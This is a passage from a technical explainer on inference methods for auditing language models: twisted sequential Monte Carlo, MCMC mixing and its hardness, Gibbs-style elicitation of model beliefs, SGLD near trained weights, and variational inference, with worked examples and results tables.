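In the earlier example, a text is equally likely to start with A or B. The optimal twists are the probabilities of the required ending, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Twists can also improve the proposal. The *twist-induced proposal* multiplies the model's probability for each token by the twist and rescales. With the optimal twists, it starts the text with A 90% of the time, which is the correct posterior, so a single particle is enough. If the learned twists were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, it would choose A 80% of the time. The final weights would be proportional to 0.9/0.8 for A and 0.1/0.2 for B, which restores the ratio of 9 to 1. Inaccurate twists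 therefore require more particles but don't change the limit, provided that no twist is zero for a text that could still meet the condition.

The optimal twist is a sum over every possible continuation:

$$\psi_t^*(s_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_{t+1:T}} p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{1:t})\, \varphi(s_{1:T})$$

φ is again the weight that the condition gives to a complete text. Before the first token, this sum is the probability of the evidence, so computing optimal twists exactly is at least as hard as answering the query. In practice, a neural network therefore has to learn to approximate them.

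### Learned twists in language models

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, introduced *contrastive twist learning* to train the twists. At each position, it minimizes the KL divergence from the correct distribution over partial texts to the twisted one. Each update raises the twist on beginnings of texts that meet the condition and lowers it on beginnings that are likely under the current twists. When exact examples are too rare to collect, the method uses weighted samples from SMC. The training is then partly circular, because updates can't raise the twist on a kind of text that the sampler never finds.

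In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter model continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the goal was to sample its stories conditioned on a classifier assigning more than 99% probability to the story being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that qualified. Weighting complete stories drawn from the model generally found none. Resampling with learned twists gave almost exact samples with enough particles, and the twist-induced proposal needed far fewer. With that proposal, resampling made no noticeable difference.

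They also compared ways to train a proposal on three tasks. The first two conditioned on a classifier's probability that a story was toxic or that a review had one star. The third, infilling, is closest to a query with late evidence. Given an opening and a 10-token ending, the program had to infer the 15 tokens in between. The table shows the KL divergence from target to proposal in nats, estimated using two-sided bounds on the probability of the evidence. The last column applies the exponential rule to the infilling results.

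| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling | Draws for infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 | 7,100 |
| SIXO twists | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 | 1,700 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 | 3 million |
| FUDGE twists | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 | 400 million |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 | 130 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 | 1.3 million |

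SIXO and FUDGE train the twists as classifiers, and the last two methods train a proposal without twists. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, minimizes the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order. It scored best on that divergence for the toxic stories, but it can leave out parts of the target, which makes importance sampling much less accurate.

On the first two tasks, a handful of draws was enough with every proposal. Infilling was much harder, even though it had only 15 unknown tokens. The divergences are averages over 2,000 endings, so the harder endings need more draws than the table suggests. Training on this task also had an advantage that an auditor may lack, because Zhao and colleagues generated 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the evidence, which makes the first 15 an exact posterior sample. This method works only for endings that the model tends to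 produce, so an auditor who has chosen an improbable ending can't use it.

Later work has reduced the computation that twists require and extended them to other kinds of model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) builds on the method of Zhao and colleagues to make bad outputs less likely, and notes that a twist-induced proposal can need two network passes per token, one for the model and one for the twist. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reduces this overhead by computing the twist from the model's last hidden state, which adds less than 5% to the running time. *Discrete diffusion models* generate text by refining a whole sequence over several rounds instead of producing it from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* adapts twists to discrete diffusion models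 that start from masked tokens.

### What the convergence guarantee leaves out

With positive twists, SMC estimates converge to the correct answer as the number of particles grows. Marion and Mathews (2018), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators*, observe that most of the theory concerns this limit, which doesn't indicate how many particles are enough. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for language models with imperfect twists. If the program runs N particles over H tokens and outputs one of the final texts, the total variation distance between that text's distribution and the correct posterior is at most

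$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right)$$

C is the largest factor by which the condition can raise the probability of any next token. χ²_h is the *chi-square divergence* from the correct distribution over the first h tokens to the twisted one. It averages the squared relative difference between the two, so it is very sensitive to texts that the twisted distribution makes too unlikely.

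The bound grows with the length of the text but not exponentially, as long as C and the χ² terms stay moderate. Even with perfect twists, C = 2 and 300 tokens, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 18 million particles. If the condition raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, C is at least 900 and the number needed rises to 8 billion. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but an auditor can't assume this.

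Poor twists cause harm by making the χ² terms large. Suppose that half of the posterior lies on texts with a certain beginning, but the twisted distribution gives that beginning a probability of one in a million. The χ² term is then about 250,000. A run with 1,000 particles will almost certainly lose the beginning when it resamples, and later weighting cannot restore it. The remaining particles may all satisfy the evidence and have similar weights.

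Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse how errors compound over T steps. An optimal twist equals the average of the optimal twists one step later, weighted by the model's probabilities. They assume that the learned twists satisfy this rule to within a factor of 1 + ε at every partial text. They show that any accuracy can be reached with enough particles, but the number their proof requires grows in proportion to (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)). They also prove that, in the worst case, the running time of any method that only samples from the model and reads the twists grows at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 300 steps, this lower-bound factor is about 200 million if ε is 0.1 and about 2 if ε is 1/300. Errors of 10% per step can therefore make a long audit impractical, while errors that shrink in inverse proportion to the length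 keep the running time polynomial.

An auditor can check this condition for any one partial text by averaging the twist over every possible next token and comparing the result with the current twist. But the theorem requires the largest error over all partial texts, including those the sampler never visits. The constants in the other bound are no easier to measure. Golowich and colleagues describe C as essentially impossible to compute in their experiments, and their estimates of χ² were too noisy to use in tests where they knew the correct twists. They replaced both with KL divergences.

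In those tests, Golowich and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. Their target was the same model's distribution under a different prompt, so they could compute the correct twists and sample the target directly. With 32 particles and texts of 32 or 64 tokens, larger divergences went with larger sampling errors, as the theory predicts. On mathematics problems, SMC solved most problems at least as often as picking the best of 32 independent attempts, but less accurate twists often led to more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that harsher twists are better at discarding wrong partial solutions but also discard some correct ones. Losing some correct solutions is harmless when the goal is to find just one, but an auditor needs the solutions in the right proportions, so success on such tasks is weak evidence that the sampled probabilities are right.

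Adding particles until the results stop changing is not a safe test either. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which samples from combinations of several models, measures approximation quality by the average logarithm of the estimated normalizing constant, and reports that this average levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles. It can also level off when every run misses the same part of the target, just as adding a few thousand draws would change nothing in the example with a million numbers.

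## Markov chains and the problem of knowing when to stop

A *Markov chain* can start from a poor guess, whereas importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo both need a proposal that already resembles the posterior. The chain makes small random changes to a complete state, and the probability of each change depends only on the current state. If the changes follow the right rule, the share of steps the chain spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability, but it is hard to know how many steps are enough.

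### Metropolis-Hastings and Gibbs sampling

*Metropolis-Hastings* works for any distribution π that a program can compute up to a constant factor. From the current state x, it repeats three steps:

1. Draw a candidate x′ from a proposal q(x′ | x).
2. Compute the acceptance probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

3. Move to x′ with probability A. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

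In the alarm example, the evidence is a sounding alarm and the state is the condition of the valve and the sensor. A simple proposal picks one of the two parts at random and switches it between faulty and working. The chance of proposing a switch is the same in both directions, so q cancels. A move from "sensor only" to "neither" has an acceptance probability of 0.009405 / 0.014850 = 0.633, with both numbers taken from the alarm table. The chain always accepts the opposite move. P(alarm) also cancels, so the auditor never has to compute the sum that makes enumeration slow.

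We can see why the rule works by imagining a large number of chains already distributed according to the posterior. At each step, a share of 0.440 × 0.5 × 0.633 = 0.139 moves from "sensor only" to "neither", and a share of 0.279 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.139 moves back. The flows cancel for every pair of states, so the chains remain distributed according to the posterior. A distribution that the chain's steps leave unchanged is called a *stationary distribution*.

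*Gibbs sampling* redraws one variable at a time from its conditional distribution given the evidence and the current values of all the others. It never rejects a draw. Suppose the chain starts with both parts working and the alarm sounding. One sweep over the two variables could go as follows:

1. **Valve.** Given a working sensor and an alarm, the probability of a valve fault is 0.009025 / (0.009025 + 0.009405) = 0.490. The draw comes out "faulty".
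2. **Sensor.** Given a faulty valve and an alarm, the probability of a sensor fault is 0.000475 / (0.000475 + 0.009025) = 0.05. The draw comes out "working".

The sweep ends in the state "valve only". If the valve draw had been "working", the probability of a sensor fault in step 2 would have been 0.612. From this start, the chance that the chain is in a state with a valve fault is 0.490 after one sweep, 0.335 after two, 0.295 after three and 0.285 after four. The true posterior probability is 0.281, and each sweep removes about three quarters of the remaining error.

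Successive states of a chain are correlated, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. In this chain, the valve's condition after one sweep has a correlation of 0.26 with its condition after the next. As a result, for a query about the valve, 10,000 sweeps give about as precise an estimate as 5,900 independent draws.

### Convergence and mixing time

A chain with finitely many states converges to the posterior from any start if it meets three conditions. The posterior must be a stationary distribution of the chain, the chain must be able to get from any possible state to any other, and it must not cycle through states with a fixed period. Gibbs sampling can fail the second condition. If the alarm sounded only when exactly one part was faulty, changing either part alone would lead to an impossible state, so the chain would never leave its starting state. A chain that always jumps between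 two states fails the third condition, because it is back at its starting state after any even number of steps.

These conditions guarantee only the limit. The *mixing time* measures how long convergence takes. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, define it by comparing chains from different starting states. If P^t(x, ·) is the distribution after t steps from x, let

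$$d(t) = \max_{x,y}\; \mathrm{TV}\bigl(P^t(x,\cdot),\, P^t(y,\cdot)\bigr)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The mixing time is the first t at which d(t) is at most 1/4. In the alarm example, d is 0.459 after one sweep and 0.118 after two, so the mixing time is two sweeps. Every further mixing time divides the distance by at least four, and five of them bring it below 0.001.

An auditor who knew the mixing time could decide in advance how long to run the chain. But Bhatnagar and colleagues observe that most applications have no useful bound on the mixing time. A user may not know whether a chain with 2^100 states mixes in 1,000 steps or in 2^50.

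### Two explanations and a rare crossing

Slow mixing often comes from separate explanations for the same evidence. Suppose a text reports the statements of twenty witnesses, who are either all honest or all part of a hoax, and each explanation has a posterior probability of one half. A chain that reconsiders one witness at a time can only get from one explanation to the other through mixtures of honest and dishonest witnesses, which are very improbable.

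If the chance of crossing is 10^-6 per step, the probability that a chain has not crossed after 100,000 steps is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

About 90% of chains spend the whole run inside one explanation. Each of them puts the probability of the hoax near 0 or near 1, when the correct answer is 0.5. Such a run looks normal because the chain moves freely among the details of its explanation and its estimates settle down quickly. The mixing time is about 693,000 steps, but one chain must run far longer than that to give a precise estimate, because a million steps are equivalent to only about one independent draw for this query. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 million steps.

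Running several chains helps only if they start in different explanations. If four chains each start in either of two explanations with equal probability, the chance that all four start in the same one is one in eight. The chance is much higher if the auditor gets the starting states from a method that almost always produces honest witnesses.

### How hard it is to test convergence

Bhatnagar and colleagues asked whether any diagnostic could reliably tell when a chain has converged. They give the diagnostic a great deal of help. It receives the complete rule for the chain's steps, written as a circuit, along with a starting state x, a time t and a correct upper bound t_max on the mixing time. Its running time may grow polynomially in t and t_max as well as in the size of the circuit. For constants c ≥ 1 and δ, it must answer

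- "yes" if the chain from x gets within 1/4 − δ of its stationary distribution before time t, and
- "no" if it takes longer than ct to get within 1/4 + δ.

In cases between these two, either answer is acceptable. They prove that for 0 ≤ δ < 1/4 the problem is SZK-hard whenever

$$c < \frac{t_{\max}}{4t} \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1+4\delta}\right)$$

SZK is the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which are interactive proofs that reveal almost nothing except that the claim is true. Theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all of these problems. If t_max is 100t and δ is 1/8, the condition allows any c below 7.19. For c = 7, the hard problem is to distinguish a chain that is within 1/8 of its stationary distribution by time t from one that is still more than 3/8 away at time 7t.

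The other results have fewer concessions. If the diagnostic must judge convergence from the worst starting state instead of a given one, the problem is coNP-hard for

$$c < \frac{3/4 - \delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{t_{\max}}{t^2 n^3}}$$

where n is the number of bits that describe a state. This makes it at least as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. If there is also no bound on the mixing time and t is written in binary, so that it can be exponentially large, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is then as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

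An auditor who has the bound t_max doesn't need a diagnostic, because running the chain for a few multiples of t_max is enough. The hard problem in that case is deciding whether the chain can be stopped sooner. Without a bound, the auditor has no known run length to fall back on. Like the theorems on exact and approximate inference, these results are about the worst case. Under the usual assumptions about computation, they rule out an efficient test that is correct on every chain, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular chain mixes quickly or to design tests that catch some failures.

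### Iterated in-context learning

Gibbs sampling needs only the conditional distribution of one variable given the others, which a language model appears to provide with little computation. The auditor puts the values of the other variables in the prompt and asks for the missing one. The evidence then always comes before the unknown, so the auditor doesn't have to condition on later text, which is hard.

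However, feeding a model's output back to it does not guarantee an informative result. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. Some chains settled into a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. Whether diversity rose or fell depended partly on the initial sentence.

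Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, designed a loop to find out what GPT-4 expected about men's lifespans. They told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age uniformly between 1 and the predicted lifespan for the next prompt. Psychologists had used the same procedure, called *iterated learning*, to measure people's expectations.

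Let d be the data in the prompt (the age) and h the model's answer (the lifespan). If the model draws h at random from the posterior p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h), and the program draws d from p(d | h), then alternating these steps is Gibbs sampling from the joint distribution p(d | h) p(h). In the long run, the answers are draws from the prior p(h). This requires the model to sample from its posterior instead of giving a best guess, and the program to generate data by the same rule that the model implicitly uses.

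Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, and statistical tests suggested that the answers settled within 1 to 11 rounds. GPT-4's priors about causes, proportions and everyday quantities mostly resembled those of people. Zhu and Griffiths also asked about events with no established human prior. They gave GPT-4 the date of an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, and asked when a later one would follow. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

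### When the model doesn't sample from its posterior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found that some models give nearly the same answer every time, even at settings that should produce varied ones. The loop can then converge to what they call a "false prior". In their coin-toss example, a prompt reports the number of heads in ten tosses, the model predicts the number in the next hundred, and a program simulates ten more tosses with the predicted proportion as the chance of heads. GPT-4's answers clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as if almost every coin were completely biased.

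A model with no such expectation could produce the same pattern by copying the observed proportion. If a prompt reports 7 heads in 10 tosses, the model gives heads a probability of 0.7, and the next ten tosses might include 8 heads or 6. The proportion drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. The expected proportion stays the same at every step, so a chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 ends at "all heads" with probability 0.7, and one that starts with 3 ends there with probability 0.3. The long-run distribution of a Gibbs sampler that meets the conditions for convergence would not depend on where it started.

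Cui and Yu therefore suggest running the chain from different starting points. GPT-4o mini's long-run answers about coins changed with the starting point almost exactly as they would if the model were copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers did not, and they centred on fair coins. On life expectancy, every model they tested gave similar long-run answers from different starting points.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a model samples from its posterior. Suppose a model always dates superhuman AI 9.5 years after the date the prompt gives for human-level AI, and the program draws the human-level date uniformly between 2024 and the model's previous answer, as Zhu and Griffiths did. Wherever the chain starts, it settles on a distribution with a median of about 2042, the same median they found for GPT-4. That median would reflect the model's view of the gap between the two milestones and the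 uniform distribution used by the program. No one has shown that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but it can't be ruled out from the medians alone.

There is also direct evidence against the sampling assumption. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the *martingale property*. A Bayesian observer who gives the next coin toss a 60% chance of heads must also give the toss after it a 60% chance, averaged over both possible outcomes of the next toss. They found that language models violate this property and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

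A chain can also use a model's choices in place of its answers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, showed GPT-4 two colours and asked which better matched an object such as a strawberry. The chain moved to the chosen colour. This samples from the model's distribution p if the model chooses a candidate x′ over the current colour x with probability

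$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}$$

a formula known as Barker's rule. A colour that is three times as probable should win 75% of the time. If the model always chose the more probable colour, the chain would climb to the most probable one and stay there.

Zhu and colleagues also ran Gibbs chains, in which GPT-4 filled in a missing number in a colour code. Both kinds of chain should have the same long-run distribution if their assumptions hold. But for lavender, the choice-based chains were 0.81 from human colour judgments on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Gibbs chains were 0.97 away. Some of the difference may be noise, because each comparison spread 500 correlated samples over 1,800 colour bins. The Gibbs chains had typically passed a standard convergence check within ten rounds.

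### Conditionals with no common distribution

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, extend Gibbs sampling to any set of variables that a prompt can describe, such as a cat's breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. At each step, their method

1. picks a variable,
2. lists all the others with their current values in random order, and
3. has the language model generate a new value for the chosen variable.

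If the model gives every allowed value a positive probability, this chain has exactly one long-run distribution and converges to it. That holds even if no joint distribution has the conditionals that the model supplies. A two-variable example shows what can happen in that case. Let U be the claim that a bridge is unsafe and R the claim that an engineer's warning about it is right. Suppose the model gives these answers:

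| Question | If the other claim is true | If the other claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is U, given R? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How probable is R, given U? | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In any joint distribution, the odds ratio between two claims is the same in both directions. Here, learning that R is true rather than false multiplies the odds of U by 16, but learning that U is true rather than false multiplies the odds of R by only 2.25. So no joint distribution can produce both rows.

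Changing only the order of updates changes the chain's long-run result. If each sweep updates U and then R, the two claims agree with probability 0.6 in the long run, because the update to R makes them agree 60% of the time. If each sweep updates R and then U, they agree with probability 0.8. Picking a claim at random each time gives 0.7. Each claim has a probability of 0.5 on its own in all three cases, so the long-run value of P(R | U) is also 0.6, 0.8 or 0.7. The sweeping chains mix quickly, since each sweep shrinks the effect of the starting values to 12% of what it was. They would all pass a convergence check, but passing doesn't show that any of these numbers is the model's belief.

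Statisticians have studied such chains for other purposes. *Integrated organic inference (IOI)* (2020) points out that updating in a fixed order always preserves the conditional updated last, as in the example. According to *Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017), every update order may lead to a different distribution, and random updating to yet another. When the conditionals are compatible, the order affects only how fast the chain mixes. He, De Sa and colleagues show in *Scan Order in Gibbs Sampling* (2016) that this difference in speed can be larger than researchers had conjectured, but is at most polynomial under mild conditions. An auditor can therefore run well-mixed chains in several orders and treat different results as a sign of incompatible conditionals. Like any coherence test, this can reveal an inconsistency but can't show which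 answer to trust.

The natural candidate for a model's joint distribution is the distribution of complete lists that the model generates in one pass, averaged over all orders of the variables. Choi and colleagues state that their chain converges to this distribution if the model's answers don't depend on the order of the other variables in the prompt, and if the probability of a complete list doesn't depend on which variable comes last. They say that neither condition holds in general, and they describe the chain's long-run distribution as a compromise among the conditionals. They still use the chain to elicit the model's beliefs because they hypothesize that a model encodes its knowledge more faithfully in its conditionals than in any single pass.

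In their main test, open models labelled claims as true or false. The claims were answers to the trick questions in TruthfulQA and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The Gibbs chain labelled 64 claims together, so that each label could depend on the other 63, and each claim's final label was the most common one among 25 sampled states. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for two models without instruction tuning.

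| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 32B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim alone | 58.8 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 60.4 |
| One pass in random order | 72.0 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Gibbs | 74.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 86.9 |

The gains were smaller for instruction-tuned models, and on GSM8K the larger one did no better with Gibbs than with a single pass (92.2%). These results show that the loop can improve a model's answers. They are weak evidence about its beliefs, because the scores depend only on which label was in the majority, and a chain could favor the right label but give it the wrong probability.

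Choi and colleagues could compare complete distributions only when they had specified the target, such as random whole numbers from 0 to 99. When they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one number at a time, the numbers were strongly biased. When they asked for a long list, successive numbers were strongly correlated. Gibbs sampling substantially reduced both the bias and the correlation, but the instruction-tuned version still showed some bias.

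They also tried not to rely on the model's randomness. In one variant, a program offers the model a bet that pays $100 if a new value is more plausible than the current one, at a random price between $0 and $100. A model that accepts every favourable bet and refuses the rest reproduces Barker's rule without randomizing its choices. The 8-billion-parameter model seemed to accept and refuse at random, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering came much closer to the target.

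None of these experiments measured a mixing time. Choi and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide how many early steps to discard (ten sweeps for the true-or-false task) and did not apply formal convergence diagnostics. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

### Chains over weights

Markov chains are also the standard way to sample the posterior over a network's weights. Redrawing a billion weights one at a time would be far too slow. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, moves them all at once:

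$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(u_s) + \gamma u_s\Bigr] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_s$$

Here u is the displacement from the starting weights, η the step size, n the number of training examples and L_B the average loss on a small random batch of them. The inverse temperature β is 1 for the ordinary posterior, and γ sets the strength of a prior that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Without the random noise ξ, the update would be ordinary training, which lowers the loss until the weights settle. The noise keeps the weights moving around the low-loss region.

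The long-run distribution is exactly the posterior only in the limit of very small steps. The size of the error is easy to calculate for a single weight whose posterior is normal with variance s². Let ν² be the variance that the random batches add to the gradient. A step turns a variance V into (1 − η/2s²)²V + η + η²ν²/4, and setting this equal to V gives the long-run variance:

$$V = s^2\;\frac{1 + \eta\nu^2/4}{1 - \eta/(4s^2)}$$

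With s² = 1, η = 0.4 and exact gradients, V is 1.11 instead of 1. If the batches add a variance of 10 to the gradients, V is 2.22, more than twice the correct value. Running the chain longer doesn't help, because it has already converged to the wrong distribution. A Metropolis-Hastings acceptance step would correct the error, but the usual version needs the loss on the whole training set at every step.

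Smaller steps reduce the bias but slow the chain, which is a serious problem when the loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.01 in one direction and 100 in another. Keeping the bias in the steep direction to 11% requires a step size of 0.004, even with exact gradients. The chain then needs about 50,000 steps in the flat direction to lose most of its dependence on its starting point.

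In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues showed how much computation more careful sampling takes. They used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which gives the weights a random momentum, follows the gradient for many small steps and then accepts or rejects the result. They computed every gradient on the full training set, using 512 specialized processors for networks that were tiny compared with language models. Averaging predictions over the sampled weights gave better accuracy than ordinary training, but surprisingly poor accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. Methods that need less computation, including SGLD, produced noticeably different predictive distributions from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

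The chains in that study mixed better in their predictions than in their weights. This may be enough for averaging predictions, since many different settings of the weights define the same function. Reordering the 100 units of a hidden layer, for example, gives about 10^158 equivalent networks. Better mixing in predictions doesn't help an auditor who wants to study one particular unit or attention head, because a chain that explores the whole posterior may change what that unit or head computes.

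### Sampling near the trained weights

Interpretability researchers keep the Markov chain close to the trained weights w*. They mostly use it to estimate the *local learning coefficient* λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain those weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss scales as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. If there are d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. If the loss is (u + v)², changes in u and v can cancel, so λ is only 1/2 although there are two weights.

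*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate, which averages the loss over draws from a localized posterior:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad p(w) \propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2}$$

The term with γ is a normal prior centred on w*. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same kind of prior instead of a sharp boundary and notes that the estimate is meaningful near a local minimum of the loss.

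Researchers can check such estimates in deep linear networks, where the exact λ is available. *From Global to Local* (2025) did this for networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters and found that versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight performed best. On other networks, researchers have to use judgment to choose the settings. The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed separate tuning for numerical stability, and their step sizes differed by a factor of up to 300.

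By 2026 researchers had applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) wrote in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that nobody had an independently identified mechanism to check against at that scale, or a reference for how far the draws may move. They supplied both for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They used interventions to find the parts of the model that help it close nested brackets, and defined a region of weights in which its predictions barely change, requiring among other limits that the divergence from the original predictions stay within 0.02 nats.

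SGLD with standard settings left that region, moving each weight by several times its typical size. When the pull was strong enough to keep the draws inside, they followed only the prior and contained almost no information about the loss. The chains also hadn't settled. In 90.5% of the runs on single components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks), the average loss was still rising during the steps the method kept. Discarding the early steps typically multiplied the estimates by about 1.9 but hardly changed the ranking of the components.

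Ji and colleagues then used a more careful sampler, with an acceptance step, on seven components. They ran it at different temperatures and distances, once with the real loss and once with a quadratic approximation. Both versions passed the main convergence check in 405 of 630 cases. Most failures occurred where the loss influenced the draws most, because the steepest directions force small steps, which makes movement in the other directions slow. The chains passed mainly at the smaller distances, where the posterior was still close to the prior and the draws gave the least information about how the data constrain the weights.

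Inside the region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so Ji and colleagues could calculate most of the estimate from its curvature without a chain. The result depends on the chosen scale. If τ is the inverse temperature and r the width of the prior, a direction with curvature μ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau r^2\mu}{1+\tau r^2\mu}$$

With τr² = 100, a curvature of 1 contributes 0.495 to the total and a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.045. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures had no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the total kept growing as τ increased.

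The estimates did contain some information about function. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the estimates for the model's 144 components and the effects of removing each one was 0.64. On brackets in natural text, it was only 0.16.

A local sample can therefore support claims about how much a network's predictions change when its weights move slightly, provided the draws stay where the auditor says they do. It can't show what other well-fitting networks would predict. In the earlier example of two equally good sets of weights, a chain kept near the set that gives 0.9 will return an average close to 0.9 instead of 0.7, with little sign of uncertainty, no matter how long it runs.

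## Fitted approximations and networks trained to answer queries

An auditor can also use *variational inference*, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that is easy to query and adjusts it to fit as well as possible. An auditor with many queries can train a network that returns an approximate posterior for any evidence. Both methods turn inference into optimization, which is often fast, but the auditor can't tell from a finished optimization how far the result is from the posterior.

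### The evidence lower bound

Let z be the latent variables, e the evidence and q(z) a distribution from the chosen family. Because p(z, e) = p(e) p(z | e), the following holds for every q that the posterior covers:

$$\ln p(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(z,e)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid e)\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. A program can estimate it by drawing samples from q, without knowing p(e). The left side doesn't depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO from changing q lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln p(e).

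In the alarm example, a simple family treats the two faults as independent given the alarm. The member with the highest ELBO gives a valve fault a probability of 0.158 and a sensor fault 0.480. Its ELBO is −3.583, so P(alarm) is at least 0.0278. The true value is 0.0338, and its log exceeds the ELBO by the KL divergence, 0.194 nats.

The optimization has succeeded here, but its answer to the valve query is far from the true 0.281, and running the optimizer longer would not change this. The earlier independent approximation, which gives each fault its correct probability, is also in the family. Its divergence is higher, at 0.233 nats, so the method selects the approximation that gets the valve wrong.

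### How a fit loses an explanation

The error can be much larger when the posterior has two separate peaks. In the earlier example, twenty witnesses are either all honest or all part of a hoax. Suppose the posterior probability of the hoax is 0.3, and all mixtures of honest and dishonest witnesses together have a probability of about one in a million. The approximating family treats the witnesses as independent.

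A member of this family can't cover both peaks without putting most of its probability on mixtures of the two, where the posterior has almost none, and that makes KL(q ‖ posterior) large. Putting nearly all of q on honest witnesses gives a divergence of only −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats. The best fit therefore assigns the hoax a probability close to 0, and an auditor looking for deception would miss it.

Minimizing KL(posterior ‖ q) instead gives each witness the correct 0.3 probability of lying, but it gives the hoax as a whole a probability of 0.3^20, about 3 × 10^-11. It also requires averages under the posterior, which is why variational inference normally minimizes KL(q ‖ posterior).

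Repeating the fit from different starting points can help. A fit that starts near the hoax may stay there and end with a divergence of 1.20 nats. Its ELBO is 0.85 lower than the honest fit's, and e^0.85 is about 2.3, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. An auditor who found both fits could therefore use their ELBOs to recover the relative weights of the two explanations. But if every fit starts near honest witnesses, the auditor can't tell from the ELBO that another peak exists.

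### Amortized inference and its errors

Ordinary variational inference needs a new optimization for each piece of evidence. *Amortized inference* instead trains one network to map evidence to an approximate posterior, so each later query requires only running the network once. For example, the encoder in DreamerV3 infers a latent state from an image.

The answer can then be wrong for several reasons. Suppose a network handles many patterns of alarms and sensor readings, and its answer for the single alarm diverges from the posterior by 0.260 nats. That total might break down as follows.

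| Source of error | Nats | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Family: no independent distribution fits the posterior | 0.194 | A richer family |
| Amortization: the best possible weights don't give the best fit for this evidence | 0.016 | A larger network, or a separate fit for this query |
| Training: the actual weights aren't the best possible ones | 0.050 | More or better training |

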